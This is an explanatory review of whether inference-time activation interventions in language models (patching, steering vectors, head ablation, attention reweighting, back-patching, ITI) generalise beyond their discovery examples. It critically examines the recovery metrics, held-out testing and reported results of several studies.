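# Whether inference-time activation interventions in language models generalise beyond their discovery examples

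## What an inference-time intervention is and what counts as generalising

Language models make errors that their developers would like to correct without training the model again. One option is to change the computation while the model runs: overwrite or adjust some of the numbers that it produces between input and output, and leave its stored weights as they were. The field calls running a finished model "inference", so a change of this sort is an inference-time intervention. (One 2023 method took Inference-Time Intervention as its name. The abbreviation ITI refers to that method alone.)

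Researchers usually find an intervention using a few examples where they know the right answer, such as prompts on which the model wrongly compares two decimal numbers. They compare a run that fails with one that succeeds, look for how the model's activations differ, and edit them. They use these discovery examples to choose where to intervene, in what direction and how strongly. An edit tuned on twenty prompts may work on all of them but fail on a new one. How likely this is depends on the kind of edit and on how the new prompt differs from the discovery examples.

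### The parts of the model that researchers change

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at every token position. The model then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the sum twice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for locating and changing model internals, write the two additions like this, leaving out some rescaling steps:

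x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The feed-forward block, also called the MLP, processes each position separately. The attention block moves information between positions and consists of many attention heads that run in parallel. An activation is any intermediate vector that the model computes at one layer and position, such as the residual stream or the output of one head.

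An attention head computes a query vector q for the current position, and a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j for each available position j. The attention score for position j is the dot product q·k_j divided by the square root of the number of entries in q. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and writes the sum (after one more matrix) into the residual stream. The weights therefore determine which positions the information in the value vectors comes from. Zhang and colleagues use "attention score" for the number after softmax, but "weight" is clearer.

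After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Activation patching, step by step

The standard way to find which activation matters is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a pair of prompts about landmarks.

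1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations. This is the reference run, and the answer is "Paris".
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output, "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place, for example the output of one head, overwrite the activation with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower run.
4. Compare this patched run with step 2. If the output has moved towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that separates the two landmarks.

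Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every head or layer shows which ones matter. Both answers in this pair are correct, since the Colosseum is in Rome. To repair an error, a researcher picks a second prompt that the model gets wrong, so step 2 becomes the failing run. The operation is the same, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, the purpose changes from diagnosing the model to controlling it.

To express the result as a number, take the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one as the score of each run. Recovery is then the share of the gap that the patch closes:

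R = (patched score − failing score) / (reference score − failing score)

Suppose the reference run scores 4, the failing run −2 and the patched run 1. Then R = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. An R of 0 means that the patch did not change the score, and 1 means that it restored the reference score. R can also be below 0 or above 1.

In this example the patched score is positive, so the model's answer is right even though the patch closed only half the gap. With a reference score of 1, a failing score of −5 and a patched score of −1, recovery is higher, about 0.67, but the answer is still wrong. Some studies instead measure recovery as the share of errors corrected, and the two measures can rank the same patches differently.

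R is also unreliable when the reference and failing runs score almost the same, because its denominator is then close to zero. For that reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, keeps only prompt pairs whose score gap exceeds 0.5 and whose reference score is positive. This filter is sensible, but it means the average recovery describes only those pairs.

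High recovery is also easy to achieve if the patch comes late enough. Copying the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer makes R exactly 1 on any task, because the next-token logits depend on nothing else. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the general point with an invented circuit (a subset of the model's components that together carry out some behaviour) that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer maps the combination to "Prize". Copying just the neuron's activation from a clean run restores the answer, even though the circuit needs the head, because the clean activation already reflects everything upstream of it. Since that activation already encodes the answer, pasting it into a different question will tend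 to make the model produce "Prize" again.

Their guide also distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying activations from a clean run into a failing one ("denoising") shows which are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying them from a failing run into a clean one ("noising") shows which are necessary to keep it. If an output needs both activations A and B, restoring A alone does not fix it, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either is enough, restoring A alone fixes the output, and corrupting A alone does not break it. A repair is a denoising experiment, so its success shows that patching the site is enough to restore the behaviour, but not whether the error arose there.

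### How the corrupted prompt and the metric decide what looks important

A patching experiment identifies components that respond to the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that handle the person but miss any that would behave the same for both, such as those that register that the answer is a country. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, accordingly uses two kinds of altered prompt, one that swaps the letter of the correct option and one that swaps its content.

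Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter by comparing two ways of corrupting the prompt. They either added random noise to the vectors of the key tokens or swapped those tokens for similar ones (Eiffel Tower for Colosseum). On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16. This peak was two to five times higher than the one under token swaps, which hardly stood out.

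They then turned to a smaller model, GPT-2 small, and to sentences of the form "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had mapped the heads involved, so the results could be checked against it. With probability as the metric, swapping tokens identified three of the four heads in one known group and neither of the two in another. Adding noise identified two heads in the first group and one in the second. The choice of which tokens to corrupt mattered even more. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three heads that copy the name into the answer, while corrupting the first "John" together with "Mary" revealed all three under almost every technique.

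Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways no real input would. In clean runs, the name-copying heads put an average attention weight of 0.58 on "Mary". Token swaps preserved this pattern with the names exchanged, but noise left the heads' attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring a set of upstream heads then brought the logit difference back to 1.04 under swaps but only 0.49 under noise.

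The choice of metric can hide a component altogether. One head in this circuit is known to work against the right answer. Under token swaps, the average probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. A head counted as harmful if patching it lowered the probability by at least 0.027. This head scored −0.022, so it was missed when measured by probability but detected when measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps and logit difference. Their models were small by current standards, at most 6 billion parameters, but a probability near zero has little room to fall in a model of any size.

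Logit difference can also mislead when used to judge repairs, because it rises when the right answer's logit increases or the wrong answer's logit falls. A failing model often puts a high probability on its wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model and pushes all answers closer to equal will also raise the score. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately. They also note that patching results are evidence only about behaviour on the distribution of prompts used in the experiment.

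### Four kinds of intervention, and what each one reuses

"Does it generalise?" means different things for different interventions, because they carry different things over to a new input.

Copying an activation from another run carries over the least to new examples. In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied models given an instruction (cook vegan) and a retrieved document that partly contradicts it (a tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone). For every task, they wrote a second version whose document agrees with the instruction, ran the model on it, and copied activations from that run into the original one. Replacing only the value vectors achieved 65 to 83 percent of the repair from the full attention replacement, depending on the model, while replacing only the attention weights achieved 15 percent or less. The fault therefore lay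 mostly in the information the attention heads delivered, and much less in where they attended.

Such a study can reuse only the location of the intervention on the next task. The activation values come from a new reference run each time. That run needs a matching prompt on which the model succeeds, and anyone who has such a prompt could use the model's answer instead of intervening.

The two prompts must also line up token by token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) limits its patching to misspelled and replaced words because dropping or inserting words shifts every later position. Matched prompts are even harder to build for step-by-step reasoning, since changing a number or an operator may disrupt the reasoning. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) avoids this by comparing prompts that ask for reasoning steps with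 prompts that do not.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses an intermediate method, inserting an activation averaged over many clean runs. This average can be stored and reused without a partner prompt, but it keeps mainly what the clean runs had in common and loses the details of each item.

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations, so it reuses the same direction on every input. The researcher computes h′ = h + αd, where h is the activation, d the direction and α the strength. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies false claims that models correct when they see them alone but let pass inside a routine request. Its d is the average difference between activations in the two situations, scaled to length 1. Once stored, d can be added on any input without anyone knowing which claim is false, but this also changes activations on requests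 that contain no false claim. Chen and colleagues regard a static vector as sensitive to the coverage of the examples used to compute it. They offer an alternative that reuses a rule instead of a direction. It amplifies the tokens whose share of attention rises sharply between early and late layers, so what changes depends on the model's attention on the new input.

Removing an attention head, or ablation, means setting its output to zero or to an average. The list of heads chosen on the discovery examples is then reused on new inputs. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted a model's answers by correctness and confidence, typically using fewer than 50 examples. They then scored every head by learning how far they could turn it down without changing the answers in each group. Their candidates for removal were heads that support confident errors, plus heads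 that do not support confident correct answers. They switched off the top six to eight for every test question, without using its label or content. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) describes a variant in which a trained classifier picks the head for each input, so the selection rule carries over instead of a fixed list. When one head is removed, others sometimes take over part of its function, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where they compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

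Reweighting attention leaves the value vectors unchanged and changes how much each token counts. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an earlier method, PASTA, which multiplies the weights on chosen tokens by a factor α greater than 1, then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1 again. If the chosen tokens hold a weight of 0.1 and α is 5, their new weight is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36. Adding about 1.6 to their scores before softmax has the same effect. Li and colleagues' own method also raises the scores before softmax, but does so by altering the key vectors, which avoids storing the full table of weights. With both methods, the heads, the strength and the rule carry over to new prompts, but someone must mark the tokens to emphasise in each one, which is a demanding requirement when finding the relevant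 passage is most of the problem.

### The order of tests

Tests of generalisation range from easy to hard. The examples below use a hypothetical repair found on prompts of the form "The [landmark] is in the city of" that the model completes incorrectly.

| Test | What differs from discovery | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery examples | Nothing | The landmarks used to choose the layer and strength |
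| New items, same template | The content | Another landmark in the same sentence |
| New wording | Phrasing, format or language | "Which city would I visit to see the Colosseum?" |
| New datasets or error types | The task, or the reason for the failure | A question with a misleading hint |
| Other models | The weights | A retrained version, or a different model family |

The order is rough, since a small change of format can weaken an intervention's effect more than a change of subject. The tests from the third row on involve a distribution shift, which is a systematic difference between the discovery examples and the later inputs.

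Examples count as held out only if they played no part in any choice, including the choice of layer and strength. If researchers try thirty layers on the test questions and report the best one, the test questions become discovery examples. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses the usual safeguard of splitting the data, with 80 percent of its 10,000 addition problems for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for the final test. The thousand test problems are properly held out, but they are all sums of three ten-digit numbers, so they only test generalisation to new items from the same template.

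The same row of the table can be a harder test for some interventions than for others. If an intervention uses a separate reference run for each new input, success on held-out items shows that the location was right. Success on the same items is harder for a steering vector, because it has no correct answer to draw on. Both need a matched control that applies the same treatment to a similar number of random components, or uses random directions of similar size.

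It is initially unclear what would count as "the same intervention" in a different model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary. If the same architecture is trained twice on the same data from different random starting points, there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in both models.

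Trott lists five ways mechanisms might correspond across models: by function, by position, by when they form in training, by their relations to other components, and by their geometry. Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine training runs of each of four small models. The heads formed at very similar points in training, after about 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied considerably more. A list of heads may therefore still be valid after further training of the same model, because the numbering doesn't change, but be useless for a model trained from scratch. For a new model family, researchers can reuse the search procedure, but they have to run it again to find the heads.

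### Why recovery needs preservation beside it

Discovery examples are mostly failures, so there is little on them for an intervention to break. Ordinary inputs are different. Preservation is the share of initially correct answers that stay correct, and if a is the original accuracy, p preservation and r the share of errors corrected, then

new accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)·r

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an intervention corrects half of its errors (r = 0.5) and preserves 94 percent of its correct answers (p = 0.94). The model gains 50 correct answers and loses 54. On a harder set, where it starts with 500 of 1,000 correct, the same intervention gains 250 and loses 30. An intervention can therefore raise accuracy substantially on difficult questions and lower it in everyday use, even when r and p are the same in both settings.

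Published results show losses of this size. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) tested an intervention that acted only on solutions flagged as probably wrong. It corrected 26 of 90 wrong solutions but made 14 correct ones wrong. In *ChainSearch* (2026), steering all 22 selected heads on 256 held-out problems improved 3 outcomes and worsened 7.

Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, examined how models decide whether to call a tool, ask for clarification, answer directly or decline. On Qwen2.5-7B, their intervention corrected 92 decisions and broke 13 correct ones, a net gain of 79. On Phi-3.5-mini, the net gain was 55, but the intervention broke 52 of the 93 correct decisions to which a classifier applied it. The breakage rate is lower as a share of all correct decisions in the test set, because the classifier left most of them alone. Li and Li report both rates because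 the lower one measures the harm to the whole system and the higher one measures the risk to a correct decision that the intervention reaches.

When there are more than two possible actions, an intervention can also change a wrong answer to another wrong answer. On Qwen3-8B, two methods had nearly the same net gain, but 73 percent of the wrong answers that one method changed became the intended action, compared with 64 percent for the other.

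## Single errors repaired by copying from a correct run

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, answers the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" correctly in some prompt formats and incorrectly in others. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) describes a repair that worked in all 1,000 trials, but there is almost no evidence that it works on anything else.

Sandoval tried three formats. Given the bare question followed by "Answer:", the model correctly chose 9.8 every time. With "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, the model got it wrong every time, although the appendix presents this prompt as the one that works. Meta's official chat format also produced the error, in either 95 or 100 percent of runs; the paper gives both figures. Sandoval took the reference run from the bare format and the failing run from the Q-and-A format.

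To find where the two runs diverge, Sandoval used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. The runs looked similar until layer 25 of 32, where the working run began to favour "9" while the failing run favoured "both". But copying all of that layer's activations from the working run into the failing one produced gibberish (strings of slashes and the letters "php"), as did copying layer 23, 27 or 28.

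Sandoval concludes that the two formats use incompatible internal representations, but the result may simply come from misaligned positions. The "Q:" at the start of the failing prompt shifts every later word, so an activation computed for one word is copied onto another.

Copying only the output of the attention block worked better, but only at layer 10, where the model answered 9.8. At layers 6 to 9 the error stayed or the answer became ambiguous, and from layer 11 onwards the error stayed. Copying in the reverse direction, from the failing format into the working one, produced the error. Sandoval therefore has evidence from both directions that attention at layer 10 matters for this one question. It is not entirely clear what the patch copied, because Sandoval sometimes describes it as replacing the attention output and sometimes as replacing the attention weights. Replacing the weights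 would leave the value vectors unchanged.

### The eight even-numbered heads

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval reports that copying any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads repairs the error, that copying seven or fewer always fails, and that no combination of odd-numbered heads works. Sandoval infers from this that transformers may divide computation between even and odd heads.

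That would be very surprising because, as Trott observed, a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, and nothing in the architecture treats even-numbered heads differently from odd-numbered ones. Heads in this model do share key and value vectors in groups of four neighbours, but each group contains two even-numbered and two odd-numbered heads.

The paper also contradicts itself about how many heads the repair needs. According to its introduction, the repair needs all 32 heads, and no subset achieves even partial success. One figure shows a 100 percent success rate for every even head on its own, while a table lists 0 percent for single heads.

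The amount of testing described also doesn't fit the stated computing time. Sandoval describes trying every combination of one to sixteen heads from each group, with 50 trials per combination. Each of the two groups has 65,535 such combinations, so this would take about 6.6 million runs. The whole project reportedly took four to five hours on one GPU, which would require more than 360 runs a second, one at a time. Sandoval presumably tested only a sample of the combinations.

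The proposed explanation for the threshold does not work either. Sandoval analysed layer 10 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into a larger set of more interpretable features. A correct comparison supposedly needs five active numerical features. Each even head contributes to two or three of them, so eight heads guarantee all five and seven guarantee only four.

Suppose that a feature becomes active when at least one copied head contributes to it. If every set of eight heads succeeds, then at most seven heads can fail to contribute to any given feature. Each feature can therefore make at most one set of seven fail, the set of seven heads that don't contribute to it. Five features could explain at most five failures, but Sandoval claims that all 11,440 possible sets of seven heads from the sixteen fail.

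Sandoval found a second threshold by replacing the attention pattern in steps of 10 percent. The repair never worked below 60 percent and always worked from there up. Sandoval takes this as a sign that the model switches between discrete modes of computation, but a threshold would appear even if the logits changed smoothly, because the model outputs whichever token has the highest logit, so its answer to a single prompt has to flip all at once somewhere.

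### What 1,000 successes are worth

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Sandoval used temperature 0, fixed the random seed and ran the prompts one at a time to keep the computation deterministic. Under those settings, running one prompt 1,000 times tests whether the software is stable, but provides no more information about other prompts than running it once.

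The difference is easy to calculate. If a repair works on a share p of all prompts, the chance that it works on n independently chosen prompts is pⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 0.997 for 1,000 independent prompts, which matches the lower end of the interval Sandoval reports, but it is 0.05 for one prompt. Ten different prompts without a failure would have raised the bound to 0.74, and 59 to 0.95, using far less computation.

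Even 0.05 is generous. The formula assumes a prompt drawn at random, and this was the prompt on which Sandoval searched for the layer.

Some of the other percentages are hard to reconcile with the method. In a comparison of six model families and sizes, Sandoval ran the same prompt ten times per model at temperature 0 and lists error rates such as 85 and 95 percent. Ten runs can only produce multiples of 10 percent, and at temperature 0 every run should give the same output, so the rate should be 0 or 100. The 95 percent figure for the chat format should also be 0 or 100 for the same reason.

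### Five pairs of numbers

Sandoval did test the repair beyond 9.8 and 9.11, on four more pairs.

| Pair | Bare format | Q-and-A format | Success of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | 100% |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Not applicable |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Not applicable |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Not applicable |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | 0% |

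Sandoval writes that the intervention succeeds whenever the error appears, and reports success on 80 percent of the pairs. The appendix lists four successes out of five, but only two pairs showed the error, and the patch repaired one of them. The 80 percent seems to include the three pairs that had no error to repair.

The patch's only recorded success is on the error it was discovered on. It was tried on one other error, the comparison of 10.9 with 10.11, and failed. This wasn't a clean test, because the bare format gave an unclear answer for that pair, so there was no reliable correct run to copy from. Sandoval suggests that the two-digit numbers split into tokens differently.

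Applying the patch to the three pairs that the model already got right would have been a small test of whether correct answers stay correct.

The error looks narrow, since the model had no trouble comparing 8.7 with 8.12, which is as difficult as comparing 9.8 with 9.11. Sandoval cites an earlier case study by the research organisation Transluce, which linked the error to neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, and reduced it by 21 percent by suppressing those neurons. An association with "9.11" in particular would explain why the model has no trouble with 8.12, but not why it has trouble with 10.11.

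Sandoval also tried a steering vector covering eight neurons that were more active in the failing format, which would have been closer to a reusable fix. It failed at every strength tested, even on the original question. That leaves the attention patch, which requires the model to have already answered the same question correctly in another format. The study appears to have no published replication or later version.

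### Back-patching and the search over layers

Research on two-step questions has used hundreds of errors instead of one. But the researchers could pick a different patch for each question, knowing the right answer.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Here a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. For each of six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, they collected between 202 and 595 prompts that the model got wrong although it could answer both steps separately.

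They then looked for the layer at which each name appears, using a technique from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). The researcher pastes an activation into a separate prompt written to elicit a description, then reads what the model produces. "John Lennon" tended to appear in early layers, at the end of the words "the performer of Imagine", and "Yoko Ono" in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model gets some questions wrong because the first answer (here, Lennon) appears only after the layers that hold the fact needed next (who his wife is).

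Back-patching gives the model another chance to use those layers. It stores the activation at, say, layer 20, runs the same prompt again, pastes the stored activation into the same position at layer 5 and lets the computation continue. The copied activation comes from the failing run, so no correct run is needed. The researcher needs the right answer only to find which pair of layers works.

With this method, Biran and colleagues got the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, depending on the model and on which of the two positions they patched. A question counted as solved if any pair of layers produced the answer.

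That rule allows a lot of attempts. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs in which the target comes before the source. Suppose that each pair had a 1 percent chance of producing the right answer by luck, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − 0.99⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 0.993

so the search would "solve" 99.3 percent of questions with a patch that almost never works. Independence is unrealistic here. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so their patches tend to succeed or fail together, and if all 496 pairs behaved identically the chance would stay at 1 percent. The truth lies somewhere between, and the published success rates do not show where.

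There are some signs that luck doesn't explain all the successes. LLaMA 3 70B, with 80 layers and 3,160 layer pairs, reached about 57 percent, no better than Pythia 6.9B, with 32 layers and 496 pairs. When Biran and colleagues patched the last word of the prompt in LLaMA 2 13B, the successes clustered where the source layer was late and the target layer early, as their explanation predicts. But their maps show only how the successes are distributed among the pairs, not the accuracy of any one pair across all questions, which someone applying the method to a new question would need to know.

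The same rule may understate the side effects. Biran and colleagues report that accuracy stayed at 100 percent on questions the model already answered correctly, which means that for each question, at least one pair of layers left the answer intact. Using the same pair for every question might well break many of those answers.

They state that back-patching is not a practical inference method, because only some patches give the right answer, but could become one if the layers could be selected efficiently in advance. That would mean choosing the pair of layers on one set of questions and testing it on another, as later studies do with attention heads. For anyone who only wants better answers, they recommend chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps.

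*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how far Biran and colleagues' explanation extends. It tested questions with up to four steps and found the order they describe on two-step questions. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, however, the final answer became readable at the last word at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first intermediate name did at the subject of the question (layer 5.6). In the same comparison, the older GPT-J-6B kept the expected order, with the intermediate name readable at layer 5.4 and the final answer at 9.5.

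Liu and colleagues propose that models recall the facts for several steps at once, and that later layers extract the relevant one. In their account, back-patching works by restoring recall that was too weak in the early layers. If they are right, a pair of layers that suits two-step questions could be wrong for longer ones, because there may be no fixed sequence of steps for the patch to repair.

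### The Patchscopes repair of 46 questions

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used their technique to correct errors on two-step questions, such as who is the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic. They generated 1,104 of these questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on LLaMA, could recall both facts separately.

The patch splits the question in two. The model processes "the company that created Visual Basic" separately, and its activation at the last word should represent Microsoft. The patch moves that activation to the end of "The current CEO of", so the model can continue as if the name had been there. It also blocks attention between the two halves so that neither affects how the model processes the other.

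The unaided model answered 19.57 percent of the questions, or 9 of 46. The patch raised this to 50 percent, or 23. With the instruction "Let's think step by step", the model reached 35.71 percent. (No whole number out of 46 gives that percentage, so it probably comes from a smaller set, such as 15 of 42.)

The comparison favours the patch in two ways. First, Ghandeharioun and colleagues again counted a question as solved if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 combinations when the target need not come before the source. The other two methods got one attempt each. Second, they cut off every answer after 20 tokens, which is enough to give a name but leaves very little room for step-by-step reasoning.

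The patch also required knowing where the first step of each question ends and where its answer belongs in the second. The researchers knew these positions because they had assembled the questions from those parts. They acknowledge this, and call the experiment a proof of concept rather than a competitor to chain-of-thought prompting. They suggest that a system might learn the right positions. Until one does, a user with an ordinary question would have to divide it by hand, and could then just ask the model the two halves in turn.

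### Copying from a different example

All these patches use activations computed from the same question the model got wrong, so any of them may carry all or part of the answer into the new run. Two studies from 2026 test this by taking the activations from a different example. If the patch still helps, it must carry something common to both examples.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* uses 32 arithmetic word problems and a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The patch copies the outputs of selected attention heads from a run with written reasoning into a run without it, at the point where the model is about to answer. The main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs' next-token probabilities, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 0.693.

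Without a patch, the average divergence was 0.3865. Copying activations from the same problem reduced it to 0.2415. Copying them from another, randomly chosen problem reduced it to 0.2594, which is 88 percent of the same-problem reduction. But activations from another problem recovered much less of the gap between the correct token and its strongest competitor, averaging 0.096 compared with 0.178 for the same problem. This pattern makes sense if much of the patch's effect is to make the output look like the end of a worked solution, whatever the numbers in it.

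The transfer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers did not choose the heads in advance. For each target problem, they tested the transferred activations one head at a time and combined those that moved the output closest to that problem's own reasoning run. So although the activations came from elsewhere, the choice of heads relied on the run that the patch was meant to reproduce.

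As a control, the researchers inserted random activations and report that these did not reproduce the improvement. But the control had fewer chances to succeed, because they drew one random vector per head. In the search with real activations, they ranked the heads separately for each type of word in the reasoning text (nouns, verbs, numbers and so on) and took the best three for each type.

They also switched off the selected heads while the model reasoned in writing. Accuracy fell from 65.6 percent to zero, compared with 37.5 percent when they switched off an equal number of random heads. But switching off heads selected for their response to random activations also lowered accuracy to 12.5 percent, or four of 32 problems. Much of the damage may therefore come from switching off heads that are sensitive to any disturbance.

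Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, ran a cleaner test on a simpler task. The prompt contains groups of three arbitrary words that follow a rule, either ABA (such as "lamp river lamp") or ABB ("lamp river river"), and the model has to complete a new group. Models do this almost perfectly with ten examples in the prompt but often fail with one. Wessel copied activations from a ten-example prompt, the donor, into a prompt with one example or none.

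Earlier work had identified three groups of heads for this task. The first turns words into abstract variables, the second (induction heads) applies the pattern to those variables, and the third (retrieval heads) fetches the word to output. For the induction heads, Wessel compared a matched donor, which shares its words with the target prompt, with a shuffled donor, which follows the same rule with entirely different words and so cannot supply the answer. Another control copies the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. The table gives accuracy in percent for the ABA rule with one example in the target prompt and 200 prompts per figure.

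| Model | No patch | Matched donor | Shuffled donor | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |

In Llama, the shuffled donor worked as well as the matched one. In Gemma it produced 69 percent of the matched donor's gain, and in Qwen 52 percent. The induction heads in all three models therefore carry some information about the rule that does not depend on the words, and in Gemma and Qwen they also carry some information about the words.

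The random heads changed accuracy by between −10 and +7 points across both rules in the one-example prompts. In Llama, they raised it for both rules. On the ABB rule, Llama gained 14.5 points from the shuffled donor and 6 from random heads, so the shuffled donor's effect is less impressive than it first appears.

Results for prompts with no examples are more informative, because such prompts don't indicate which rule to follow. On ABA, shuffled donors raised Llama from 2.5 to 38.5 percent and Gemma from 1 to 23 percent, while random heads left them at 5 and 0.5 percent. Shuffled donors raised Qwen only from 0 to 1 percent on ABA, but from 2.5 to 26.5 percent on ABB.

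Wessel's highest figures come from patching all the groups of heads together, using only matched donors, which lifted Gemma from 16.5 to 87.5 percent on ABA with one example. By the end of a matched donor prompt, the retrieval heads are already fetching the right word, and copying them alone brought accuracy to 67 percent. Wessel argues that if the patch merely pasted in the answer, accuracy should reach the donor's 99 percent. This is a fair point against copying as the whole explanation, but a patch could paste in the answer imperfectly. The results with shuffled donors are better evidence that the repair carries over to new examples.

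Wessel also averaged the outputs of 29 heads over many correct ten-example runs in Gemma to get one fixed vector per rule, which removes the need for a donor at the time of use. Adding the vector to new prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 percent on ABA and from 11 to 88.5 percent on ABB. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was 0.5 percent or less. The new prompts were not used to build the vector, but they were not fully held out, because Wessel used them to compare 30 combinations of layer and strength and reports the result for one of the best. The vector worked about equally well over a range of layers and strengths, which suggests that this choice inflated the result only a little.

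## Fixed changes to attention heads tested on new examples

A fixed change to attention heads can be stored and applied to every input, like the fixed vectors that Wessel built for Gemma. Other researchers have tested such changes on harder tasks by choosing the heads and the strength of the change on one sample of questions, then running the altered model on held-out questions with those choices fixed. Their matched controls use random heads or random directions.

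### Why the best head on the discovery examples disappoints

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads to choose from. Suppose that changing any one of them truly corrects 5 percent of the model's failures, independently of the others. On 50 discovery failures, a typical head will correct two or three. The chance that a given head corrects eight or more is only about 0.0032, but the chance that at least one of the 1,024 does so is

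1 − (1 − 0.0032)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.96

The best head corrects eight or nine of the 50 discovery failures about 81 percent of the time, so it usually appears to fix 16 to 18 percent. On new failures its rate will fall back to 5 percent, because its true rate is the same as every other head's. With 500 discovery failures, the best head would appear to fix about 8 percent, much closer to its true rate.

Real heads are neither independent nor equally good, so the inflation varies from case to case. (An experiment on the small model Pythia-160M, covered in the next section, put it at 6.4 points.)

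Testing on held-out examples removes this inflation but does not show whether the choice of heads mattered. In the example, the chosen head corrects 5 percent of new failures, but any other head would correct the same share. Only a comparison with randomly chosen heads would show that the choice made no difference.

### ITI and the search for truthful heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to draw out common misconceptions. Their method, ITI, has four steps.

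1. Give the model a question followed by a true or a false answer, and store the output of every head at the last token.
2. For each head, train a probe, which is a simple linear classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer is true. Use four-fifths of the data for training and the rest to rank the heads by accuracy.
3. Keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, subtract its average output on false answers from its average output on true answers, and scale the result to length 1. This is the head's direction, θ.
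4. While the model writes, add the same push to each chosen head at every token:

a′ = a + ασθ

Here a is the head's output, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along θ, and α is the strength of the change. Li, Patel and colleagues used α = 15, which shifts each changed head far outside its normal range, but they changed fewer than 5 percent of the model's 1,024 heads.

On Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, inference-time intervention (ITI) raised the main score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by declining to comment. Stronger interventions made answers more truthful but less helpful.

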